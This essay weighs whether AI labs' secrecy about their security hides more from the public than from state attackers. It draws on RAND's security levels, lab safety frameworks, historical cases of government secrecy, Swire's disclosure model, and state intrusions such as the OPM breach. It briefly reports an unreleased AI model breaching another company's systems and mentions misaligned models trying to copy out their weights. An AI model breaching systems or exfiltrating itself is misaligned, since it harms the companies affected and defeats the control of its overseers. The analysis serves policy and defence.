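# Does secrecy about AI lab security hide more from the public than from state attackers?

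## What AI labs protect, against whom, and what they publish about it

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They hold property that criminals, competitors and foreign governments have reason to steal, and they say little in public about how they guard it, usually on the grounds that details would help attackers. One argument against this secrecy is that the best intelligence services learn the defences anyway, by breaking in, recruiting insiders and studying the target from outside. If so, secrecy mainly prevents policymakers, investors and the public from judging how good the defences are. Assessing this argument requires knowing what there is to steal, who might try to steal it, and how much the labs already disclose.

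### What a thief would want

Training a model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model does its work well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because they are the product of everything costly in making a model: the data, the research, and the training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but must still pay the cost of running the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief must also know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

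A lab cannot take back a stolen copy of a model. The lab still has the original, but the thief can duplicate the copy at will and run it on their own machines, without the filters and monitoring that the lab builds around its own service. Closing an account or changing a password, the usual remedies after a breach, does not affect a file that has already been taken. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had "irreversibly leaked"; the press reports it cites concern a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Protection therefore has to work before a theft, and it is too late if outsiders discover that protection was poor only because a theft has happened.

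Weights are easier to guard in one respect: a leading model takes up terabytes, so a lab can watch for a transfer of that size or throttle it. The second target is *algorithmic insights*, the know-how behind a model, such as training methods, architectural ideas and tricks for running it cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its report on weights, describes these insights as spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and the most valuable can be the smallest. Participants in a workshop for the report thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could get out through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to a thief who has the computers, data and engineers to apply it,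 or a buyer who does. But it then improves every model its user trains afterwards.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report also supplied the vocabulary in which labs and their critics now discuss theft. It sorts attacks into five levels of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attacks of the same number. RAND defines them roughly as follows:

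| Attack | Comparable to | Budget | Defence of the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 can likely thwart them |
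| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 can likely thwart most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

RAND's OC3 class includes both outsiders and insiders because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The outsiders, such as well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies, have large attack infrastructure but no initial access to the lab. An insider, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, has far less money and skill but starts with a great deal of access.

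State operations begin at OC4. These operations have a larger staff, including specialists in human sources and physical break-ins, as well as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure. RAND places many of the world's intelligence agencies at this level and estimates that the most capable states can run more than a hundred such operations a year. OC5 adds access that a state has built up over decades, and covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. The scale rates operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence service may run an OC4 operation against one lab and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how much its government wants the result.

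A *top-tier service* is an intelligence service that can mount OC4 or OC5 operations. A *mid-tier attacker* is a skilled criminal group, a lone professional or a weaker state's service, roughly OC2 and OC3. The border is loose because RAND's description of OC3 includes no state services, and a weaker state's service counts as mid-tier only if its means resemble those of a criminal syndicate.

The defences get much more demanding at each level. SL2 amounts to good industry practice applied everywhere. SL3 cuts down the number of people and programs that can touch the weights, adds measures against insiders and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave, and a security team with experience of intelligence agencies. It also requires the lab to designate certain details of its weight security system as sensitive,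 so RAND counts some secrecy about the defences as part of the defence at the level meant for states. SL5, which RAND judged not yet possible in 2024, calls for eight layers and, except for weights in production use, a network with no connection to the outside world.

RAND based this scale on public records of real attacks and interviews with 32 experts in national security, information security and AI. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed even in broad terms about the top of the scale: some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Many of the national security experts added that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The upper half of the scale therefore rests more on judgement than on measurement, and the public record probably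 makes top-tier services look weaker than they are.

### What the 2026 documents changed

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker and asked what it would take to protect know-how from each. They list 44 *attack vectors*, single techniques that an attacker may combine, up from 38 in the 2024 report. Six of the 44 are specific to insights, including coaxing information out of staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and former employees. The 20 experts they consulted ranked human intelligence, the use of people as sources, as the most serious threat. The experts also rated several techniques, such as exploiting exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and software from careless suppliers, as feasible for every class of attacker down to OC1. These techniques rely on the lab's lapses and need little skill.

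The report then sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means that fewer people know a whole secret and it is kept in fewer places. ISL4 and ISL5 would restrict researchers' travel and communication and might need government help. A lab may reasonably choose different levels for different assets; RAND's example is SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. Readers therefore learn very little from a lab's claim to have reached "level 4" unless the lab also states what it is protecting at that level.

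RAND had called SL5 out of reach, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to specify it. The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026, from a non-profit task force founded a year earlier, and it does not bind any lab. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, so the draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare: buildings, chips, suppliers and staff vetting.

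The design centres on a network with no outside connections. The network contains sealed "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, where only approved and cryptographically signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should stop the weights from leaving even if every other measure fails, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft covers more than RAND's first report did, adding research software and the models' inputs and outputs to the weights. It also counts a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves the specific countermeasures to later versions.

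Thiergart and colleagues published all this, along with the weak points. They write that the memory protection of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, that chip makers' threat models exclude physical attacks, and that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government involvement. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a caution that being listed does not imply endorsement. Evidently, people who protect labs think much about strong defences can be published, as long as it describes a general design and not a particular lab's installation.

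In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. The note appears in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals.

### What the labs publish

In this report, *security posture* means how well an organisation is protected and against whom, while *technical detail* means how it is protected, including its architecture, settings, detection rules and known weaknesses. Labs publish some information about their security posture and little technical detail, mostly in safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what protections the company will then apply. Anthropic issued the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by the time GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published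 its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. RAND's scale appears only in the recommendations. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce specialists in making new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research, but it declines to commit to that level unilaterally. Its own plan is to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls" that the policy does not list. An earlier announcement, linked from the policy, does name attackers that ASL-3 does not cover. For the stage of automated research, the company also promises exploratory projects on defence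 against the best-resourced attackers.

Anthropic comes closer to stating a result in the Roadmap, where it says it hopes and expects to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but cannot guarantee any particular effectiveness against future attackers. A lab could stop most attackers without stopping any top-tier intelligence service, because amateurs and opportunists presumably outnumber intelligence services by a wide margin.

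Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, uses RAND's levels for its own commitments. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now sets a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, meaning SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. Those additions extend into OC3 but include no commitment on OC4. This is more useful to outsiders than Anthropic's "most", because they can look up what RAND put into SL2 and ask whether the lab has it.

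Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for "Critical" capabilities the same condition applies during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them, so the people who decide what is sufficient are all within OpenAI. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that High capabilities trigger security controls, but that the response to Critical ones was still unspecified. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* devotes about two of its roughly twenty pages to security risk management.

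Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework again. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI had found that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. That month OpenAI also disclosed a specific control, in which monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and alert staff who can interrupt it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) likewise stressed monitoring, alignment and containment. These safeguards mainly prevent harm by the model itself, so describing them reveals much less about whether a thief could break in.

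None of these statements gives test results, such as how far a hired team of attackers got and whether anyone noticed. The closest thing to evidence is Anthropic's commitment to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. In them, Anthropic must describe its security measures and discuss how well they work, though it may redact material if it discloses that it has done so. So little is public that specialists rely on estimates. In the talk *Security*, the SL5 standard's lead author went through RAND's levels, then prefaced her own estimate by saying that this was "not publicly stated anywhere".

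In 2024, RAND accepted that labs hold much information they cannot responsibly share. But it argued that outsiders need some shared understanding of how a lab's measures translate into actual security, because one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company.

### Five audiences

Those outsiders differ considerably in what they can find out. Top-tier services have staff, time, human sources and intercepted communications, and a lab's publications are one of their many sources. Mid-tier attackers begin without access unless they recruit an insider or are one. They depend much more on *reconnaissance*, which means collecting information about a target's people, systems and defences, and public documents are an easy place to start.

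Policymakers can ask a lab for private briefings, and in some places disclosure laws let them require the information. Investors can ask questions before they commit money, but labs have reason to be cautious with them too. RAND's SL4 measures include vetting investors, because a stake in a company can bring influence over it. The public, including most independent researchers and journalists, sees only what labs publish. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its Roadmap, while every full-time employee may read the full text. It says it made the redactions partly to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections.

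## The argument and its premises

Parts of the argument against secrecy are common in writing on computer security and government secrecy, but nobody appears to have set it out in full for AI labs. The version below is a reconstruction with five premises.

- Premise 1: Top-tier services learn a lab's defences without publication, through intrusion, insiders and reconnaissance.
- Premise 2: What they learn in this way is about as useful to them as a published account.
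- Premise 3: The public, investors and most policymakers have no such means of finding out.
- Premise 4: These audiences would use the information well if they had it.
- Premise 5: Other attackers would not gain enough from publication to outweigh the benefit.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply the *comparative claim*, that nondisclosure hides more from the public than from top-tier services. If a service already has information about as good as a published account, a lab withholds little from it by staying silent. The public has no other source, so the lab withholds nearly everything from them. "Finding out" must mean here learning the information before a theft, not as a result of one.

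The *publication verdict* is the further claim that labs should therefore publish more about their security. Premises 1 to 3 do not establish it. Suppose a well-financed gang has obtained the plans of a bank vault. The bank's silence about the vault now hides more from its depositors than from the gang, but it would still be foolish to print the plans in the local newspaper, because every other burglar in town could read them and few depositors could tell from them whether the vault was any good. The verdict therefore also needs premise 4, which concerns the depositors, and premise 5, which concerns the other burglars.

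Premise 5 is also more demanding than it looks, because even excellent services will sometimes fail to learn a lab's defences, and publication would then help them too. The benefit of publication, minus that help, must still not be outweighed by the help it gives other attackers.

The argument is valid only if "the defences" means the same thing in all five premises. Premise 1 is most naturally read as a claim about technical detail, such as the layout of a network, because that is what an intruder sees. Premises 4 and 5 are much more plausible as claims about security posture, such as the fact that a lab is built to stop criminals but not states. An investor can use that fact, while a criminal learns little from it that he could act on. The best repair is to read all five premises as claims about posture. Premise 1 remains plausible on that reading, since an intelligence service that knows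 how a lab's protection works can usually infer how good it is. However, the conclusion then supports publishing only a lab's posture, not its technical details.

A critic who cannot establish the verdict can still use the comparative claim. If it holds, a lab that cites foreign intelligence services to justify its silence would need another justification, presumably the danger from criminals and weaker states. But the claim is open to dispute. RAND evidently doubts premise 1 for some details, since it made secrecy about them part of SL4.

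### The argument in writing on government secrecy

The idea that secrecy mostly fails against its intended targets is at least a century old. George Creel, who ran the American censorship effort in the First World War, said afterwards that nearly everything he had asked newspapers not to print "was seen or known by thousands". The remark appears in *Secrecy*, the historical appendix to the 1997 report of the US Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy. According to the appendix, the Smyth Report, the government's own history of the atomic bomb project, published in August 1945, stated that most of the information on the bomb's development was available from unclassified sources. A year later Congress nevertheless made certain atomic information "born classified", meaning that it was secret from the start without an official having to classify it.

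Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired the Commission, and its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* treats secrecy as a form of regulation with an unusual defect, since the public cannot know how much of it there is or what it covers. The Commission held that excessive secrecy leaves policymakers poorly informed, frees the government from accountability and prevents informed debate. A critic of AI labs would name similar losses. The Commission recommended weighing the benefit of disclosure against the need for protection, item by item, and leaving information unclassified where there was significant doubt. It also wanted officials to consider the risk that a secret would be lost anyway and the secret's value to adversaries. These two considerations correspond roughly to the first two premises.

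The Commission insisted on protecting the identity of human sources, some intelligence from intercepts and images, and information that could aid terrorists. It did not conclude that the government should publish whatever its rivals probably knew. Terrorists are usually much less capable than a great power's intelligence service, so by protecting information that could aid them, the Commission in effect made an exception for the case in which premise 5 fails. It also thought governments would guard their important secrets better if they had fewer secrets overall.

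Moynihan's book *Secrecy: The American Experience* followed in 1998. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes its thesis that secrecy has put national security "in harm's way". His best-known example is Venona, the US Army's programme for reading Soviet cables. The Army began work on the cables in 1943 and broke into them by 1946, because the Soviets had used some of their one-time cipher pads twice. It read roughly 2,900 messages in whole or in part, and these identified Soviet spies within the American government.

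According to the Commission's appendix, Moscow learned of the programme early from a spy inside the codebreakers' own organisation, the Army Security Agency. There may have been an even earlier leak. Elizabeth Bentley, once a courier for a Soviet spy ring, reportedly told a grand jury that an aide to President Roosevelt had warned his Soviet contact during the war that the Americans were close to breaking the code. Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner recount her testimony in the CIA's *Venona* (1996). The American public heard nothing of the programme until the 1980s, and the government released the messages only in 1995 and 1996.

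Moynihan added that President Truman was "never told" either, which is doubtful. His evidence was an FBI memorandum of October 1949 about a quarrel among the codebreakers' superiors. An admiral wanted to share Venona with Truman and the head of the CIA, but General Carter Clarke objected. By Clarke's account, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took his side and said he would inform the president himself if the contents "so demanded". The memorandum shows that Bradley had taken charge of the decision, but not whether he later told Truman.

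Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists then found other FBI papers in the same release. They showed that in October 1950 a decrypted message had led the FBI to identify Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, as a Soviet spy, and that the FBI had passed this to the White House in "carefully paraphrased form". Warner, by then the CIA's deputy historian, reviewed the dispute in the CIA's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000). He accepted that the White House had almost certainly received Venona material by that month. But he had found no sign at the Truman Library that it reached the president, and he thought Truman's adviser probably did not raise it in a week that included an assassination attempt and a worsening war in Korea. Warner therefore considered Moynihan's view more likely, but not certain. The argument about secrecy does not depend on whether Truman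 knew, because the public's ignorance is not in doubt.

Venona supports the comparative claim well, but it supports the other premises less well than its fame suggests. The spy told Moscow at least that the programme existed, whereas published decrypts would also have shown which messages the Americans had read and which agents they had identified. Benson and Warner called continued secrecy at the time "not illogical", because officials almost certainly thought any advantage in codebreaking too valuable to give up, even one that Moscow knew about. Telling more people at home can also mean telling more spies. The Army and the FBI had this reason to keep the CIA out until 1952, because the cables showed that Soviet agents had thoroughly penetrated its wartime predecessor.

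Moynihan suggested that publishing the Venona decrypts in 1950 would have convinced the American left that Soviet espionage was real, and so prevented both the excesses of McCarthyism and the reaction against them. Nobody can test this suggestion, but the History News Network article that reported it also made a point more relevant to AI labs. Venona revealed that a handful of Russians had recruited hundreds of sources, some of whom reported on the atomic bomb project. Because Venona was secret, people who might have demanded better protection did not know how badly the FBI had done at detecting spies.

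The secret American bombing of Cambodia, which began in March 1969, fits the comparative claim even more closely, because the people being bombed would have noticed. Time's *More Revelations on Bombing*, citing congressional testimony, reports that B-52s dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs in 3,630 missions that the military left out of its ordinary records. A planning memorandum proposed simultaneous strikes on cover targets in South Vietnam and Laos to provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries", so the deception was aimed at least partly at Americans.

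Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, later said that the administration had intended to acknowledge the first strike once Cambodia or North Vietnam reacted. Hanoi made no protest, and Prince Sihanouk, Cambodia's ruler, did not object, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia*. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, favoured the bombing but said he "wanted it public". A public admission would have told Hanoi nothing new, but Kissinger's account suggests it could have forced Hanoi and Sihanouk to respond to something both preferred to ignore.

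The secret also leaked at home. The New York Times first reported the bombing on 9 May 1969, less than two months after the first raid, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation MENU Begins*. Yet EBSCO's *Cambodia invasion and bombing* dates the end of the secrecy to July 1973. The public therefore had some chance of learning about the bombing without official disclosure, but a single report did not let it judge the bombing's scale.

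Neither precedent is a strong test of premise 5, because in both the adversary that mattered already knew the secret. Disclosing the Cambodian raids would not have helped another air force, and few others stood to gain from learning that the Americans had read old Soviet cables. An AI lab, by contrast, faces many other attackers, most of whom know little about its defences. Citizens also have a claim on information that their government holds in their name, whereas a company's critics must first show that its secrecy affects people outside the company. This is not hard to show for AI labs, since a stolen model could harm people who have never dealt with the lab.

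### Swire's model of when hiding works

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and encryption policy in the Clinton administration, tried to settle when disclosure helps security and when it harms it. He started with the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity and the soldiers' slogan that loose lips sink ships, which cannot both be right everywhere. The programmers' idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything but the key.

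Swire's 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, uses a two-by-two matrix to assess when disclosure helps security. One variable is how much disclosure helps attackers, by alerting them to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The other is how much it helps defenders, by teaching them how to fix the weakness or alerting more of them to it.

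| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Disclosure is clearly right in the open-source case and clearly wrong in the military case. Where it helps both attackers and defenders a lot, defenders do best to share the information among themselves and, as far as they can, keep it from everyone else. In the public-domain case, disclosure makes little difference.

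Swire concluded that a defender resembles the military if it can tell its own people from outsiders and order its people to improve its defences. Disclosure does more good where many third parties use the same defence and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order them to fix it. An AI lab's internal network has one owner and a security team that answers to it, so technical detail about that network belongs near the military corner of the table. General designs, like the draft SL5 standard, belong further to the right because every lab can use and criticise them.

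The matrix has no place for voters or investors, who neither attack nor defend. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), comes closer to their case. It distinguishes the immediate usefulness of hiding something from two effects that openness has over time. First, attacks and outside testing lead the owner to improve the system. Second, openness makes the owner accountable, because outsiders can check whether it complies with the law or keeps its promises. Premise 4 relies on both of these slower effects, whereas disclosure can cause harm at once.

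The draft also explains why some hidden defences lose their value faster than others. Swire's example is a pit covered with leaves, which works well on the first trespasser. A trespasser who survives knows where the pit is and can tell his friends, so the usefulness of hiding it depends on whether attackers come back, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they can share what they learn. The example implies that it also depends on whether the pit can stop the first trespasser and whether the owner can dig new pits and fill in old ones between visits. If the owner moves the pits unpredictably, even a perfect map of the old ones doesn't help the next attacker.

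A firewall, the barrier between a company's network and the internet, does badly by this measure. An attacker anywhere in the world can send it thousands of probes with almost no effort and note which ones get through. Swire reported that US military computers already faced more than 10,000 attacks a month. He thought hiding the design of such systems was largely pointless, although passwords and keys must stay secret.

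These conditions give premise 1 some theoretical support when applied to AI labs. A top-tier intelligence service can attack repeatedly for years, and its teams can share what they learn. A mid-tier attacker with a few weeks and a small budget is more like the trespasser who comes once, so hiding defences helps more against him. The conditions therefore suggest that secrecy helps least against the best attackers but still helps somewhat against the rest.

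Two complications make secrecy more useful against a top-tier service than this suggests. First, as Swire pointed out in his draft, an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there, which is not true of a pit. Much of a lab's protection is monitoring, and even a service that has been inside the network may not know whether anything set off an alarm, or what did. Second, an attacker may have only limited access. In a mailing-list exchange, Dave Aitel (2004) objected to one of Swire's examples that an attacker can run a program as often as he needs to. Swire replied that this is not so when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access to it. Those conditions fit a lab's internal network much better than software that anyone can buy.

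How much an attacker learns from each attempt is hard to measure. In the model, this quantity is a variable called L, which is set to "high" or "low" rather than a number. Shostack, commenting in *Swire on Disclosure* on the version of the model that became the 2004 article, warned that a defender who underestimates L will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that an attacker will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that L was often hard to estimate.

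Shostack also qualified Swire's comparison with the stock market. In an efficient market, prices already reflect what investors know, so old news does not move them. Similarly, disclosing a weakness does not help attackers who all know about it. Shostack thought it enough that attackers have *sufficient* information, and Swire accepted that, to the extent this is true, there is less reason to withhold it. An intelligence service may therefore need only part of the truth about a lab's defences, which supports premise 2. But the same point also counts against premise 5, since a weaker attacker might be missing only one detail, which publication could supply. Shostack added that outsiders can hardly tell how well the underground trade in such information works. They can hardly tell what intelligence services hold, either.

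Even if a lab could estimate all this correctly, it might not choose what is best for everyone. In a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separated a company's security motive for secrecy from its competitive motive. The two are largely independent, so a lab may cite attackers while also thinking of rivals and customers. Swire also argued that a company's incentives can lead it to a level of disclosure far from what would be best for society. A lab's preference for secrecy is therefore weak evidence that secrecy is safer.

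### An example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic can show that the comparative claim does not settle whether to publish. The numbers here are invented and measure harm and benefit on one arbitrary scale. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to publish an account of its defences.

| Audience | Chance of knowing anyway | Effect if it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier services | 0.8 | Harm of 10 |
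| Mid-tier attackers | 0.1 | Harm of 3 |
| The public | 0.05 | Benefit of 4 |

Publication makes a difference only to those who would not have known otherwise. For each audience, the effect of publishing is therefore the chance that it would have remained ignorant, multiplied by what happens if it learns:

Cost = (1 − 0.8) × 10 + (1 − 0.1) × 3 = 2 + 2.7 = 4.7

Gain = (1 − 0.05) × 4 = 3.8

Silence keeps the account from the public with a probability of 0.95 and from top-tier services with a probability of only 0.2, so the comparative claim holds. The publication verdict fails because the harm from publishing, 4.7, exceeds the benefit, 3.8. Of that harm, 2 comes from helping top-tier services and 2.7 from helping mid-tier attackers. Either amount alone would be less than the benefit, so premise 5 has to count the help to top-tier services as well.

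If the harm from mid-tier attackers falls below 2, the verdict reverses. Changes to the other numbers can reverse it too:

| Quantity (all others unchanged) | Value in the example | Publication pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if mid-tier attackers learn | 3 | below 2 |
| Chance that mid-tier attackers know anyway | 0.1 | above 0.4 |
| Harm if top-tier services learn | 10 | below 5.5 |
| Chance that top-tier services know anyway | 0.8 | above 0.89 |
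| Benefit if the public learns | 4 | above about 4.95 |

The comparative claim is true in every row because it depends only on how likely the services and the public are to know anyway. Even when it is true by a wide margin, it doesn't settle whether to publish. Publishing can also be justified when the claim is false. If top-tier services had no chance of learning the defences on their own, silence would hide slightly more from them than from the public, and publishing would bring a loss of 12.7. A public benefit of 14 would still justify publishing, because the gain would be 13.3.

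Premise 2 fits into the same arithmetic, which assumes that an intelligence service that finds out for itself learns as much as it would from publication. If its stolen account were half as useful, silence would withhold 0.6 of the value from it on average instead of 0.2. The comparative claim would survive, since 0.6 is less than 0.95, but the harm from publishing would rise from 4.7 to 8.7. The verdict therefore depends much more than the comparative claim does on how useful the stolen account is.

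The harm figures depend on an unstated judgement about how good the defences are. Learning about a defence causes harm only if it makes a theft more likely to succeed. If a top-tier service could break into a lab whatever the lab published, disclosure would do little extra damage, and the 10 in the example would be far too high. So the weaker a lab's defences are against states, the less the danger from states justifies secrecy. Weak defences may also raise the figure for mid-tier attackers, because disclosure could show them a gap they would otherwise have missed. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of software flaws, found that full disclosure sped up attacks and spread them more widely.

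The benefit figure must already allow for readers who misunderstand the account or do nothing with it. The benefits, such as better rules or more cautious investment, are also slow and reversible, while the harms include the permanent loss of a model. Someone who thinks irreversible losses deserve extra weight should raise the harm figures before comparing the totals.

Finally, the example treats the account as a single item that the lab either publishes or withholds, but a lab can decide fact by fact. If a plain statement of security posture helps mid-tier attackers so little that their harm figure is 1, publishing it would produce a harm of 2.9 and a benefit of 3.8, even with the figures for top-tier services unchanged. If technical detail is worth only 1 to the public, which can hardly interpret it, publishing that detail would produce a harm of 4.7 and a benefit of 0.95. With these numbers,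 the lab should publish its posture and withhold the technical detail.

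## How intelligence services learn a target's defences

Nobody outside the intelligence services can check directly whether premise 1 is true of AI labs. The public evidence comes mostly from attacks on other targets: American utilities, a government personnel office and Microsoft. In each case, it matters whether the attackers learned about the defences themselves or only stole what the defences protected, because a theft can succeed without revealing how the defences work.

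### Reconnaissance

In his talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* at the USENIX Enigma security conference in January 2016, Rob Joyce explained how his staff at the US National Security Agency got into foreign networks. He had led the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, since 2013. Before that he had worked on defence, as deputy head of the agency's directorate that protects government systems.

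Reconnaissance is the first of six stages in an NSA operation, according to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016). The team examines the network electronically and sometimes physically to work out how far it extends, who the key people are and which email accounts matter, and it keeps watching until it finds a way in. Joyce, the hacking boss of the title, said that in many cases his people "know networks better than the people who designed and run them".

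Joyce's explanation, in remarks quoted in Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System*, was that owners know which technologies they intended to use, whereas the NSA knows which ones "are actually in use". The difference might be a device an employee brought in without permission, an administrator's password left in a script, or a heating controller someone connected to the office network. Nobody planned these things, so an official account of the defences would probably omit them. If Joyce is right, a patient intelligence service may end up with a more accurate picture of a lab's defences than the lab could publish.

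Knowledge of this kind also seems to last, because many owners neither change their defences nor fix known weaknesses. Joyce described cases in which the NSA tested a network, reported the weaknesses to its owner, and found the same ones when it tested again two years later.

However, Joyce named no networks and gave no success rate, and "many cases" allows for networks his unit never got to know. The NSA also had some reason for having him speak. In *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found nothing really surprising in the talk and thought the most important question was why the agency had allowed it.

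Joyce also recommended measures that would frustrate his own staff, including restricting permissions, dividing the network into segments, installing updates promptly and reading the logs. A lab that did all this would be harder to map, but not necessarily safe. Removable media can carry an attack into a network with no outside connections, as happened in Iran with the Stuxnet malware. The same risk applies to the isolated network in the draft SL5 standard.

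American agencies have described a Chinese operation that began in much the same way. Volt Typhoon is their name for a group of Chinese state hackers that broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) says the US government has confirmed these break-ins. The agencies believe the group wants to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis. Their joint advisory, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), reports that the group did extensive reconnaissance before each break-in, studying the layout of the target's network, its security measures, the usual behaviour of its users and its key IT staff.

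In some cases the hackers may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, so as not to set off alerts for unusual activity. If so, they had learned or guessed enough about the victims' monitoring to work around it. They kept access to some networks for at least five years. This evidence supports premise 1 better than Joyce's talk, because the agencies were reporting what they found in victims' networks, while Joyce was describing his own unit's skill.

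But the advisory also gives some support for secrecy. The group searched its victims' own websites for information about their networks and administrators. A service that can learn a target's defences in other ways still reads what the target publishes, presumably because reading takes little effort. Publishing its defences would therefore save even a top-tier service some work.

The victims may also have been easier to study than an AI lab. CISA and its partners urged organisations to update internet-facing systems and plan to replace equipment that manufacturers no longer support, which suggests that many victims had neglected both. A leading lab has newer equipment and more money, but Joyce's examples show that well-funded organisations also neglect simple things.

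### Intrusion

An intelligence service that gets inside a network can read the owner's documents about that network. This happened at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held the background investigations of people with security clearances. American officials blamed China for the thefts, which the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee reconstructed in a 2016 report, *The OPM Data Breach*.

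The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) learned in March 2014 that intruders were in its network. With help from other government specialists, it watched them for about two months and expelled them in late May. By then the intruders had taken manuals and other documents about OPM's systems. Another group had entered in early May with a contractor's login details, and OPM missed it when it expelled the first. Over the following months this second group took background investigation records covering more than 21 million people. OPM did not discover it until April 2015.

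The committee's staff concluded that the two break-ins were probably connected and possibly coordinated. The manuals may therefore have guided the larger theft, but nobody has shown publicly that they did. An OPM official told Congress that some of the documents were outdated. The case still shows that capable intruders will take a target's system documentation when they can reach it, which is all a single case has to show to support premise 1.

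OPM did not announce the break-in it discovered in March 2014. The public first read about it in the New York Times that July, long after the intruders had taken the manuals. This fits the claim that secrecy hides more from the public than from state attackers. But secrecy also worked against the intruders for a while. Although they had already stolen the manuals, they apparently did not know the most important fact about the defences, which was that the defenders had noticed them. Investigators could therefore watch them for two months, as with Swire's hidden camera.

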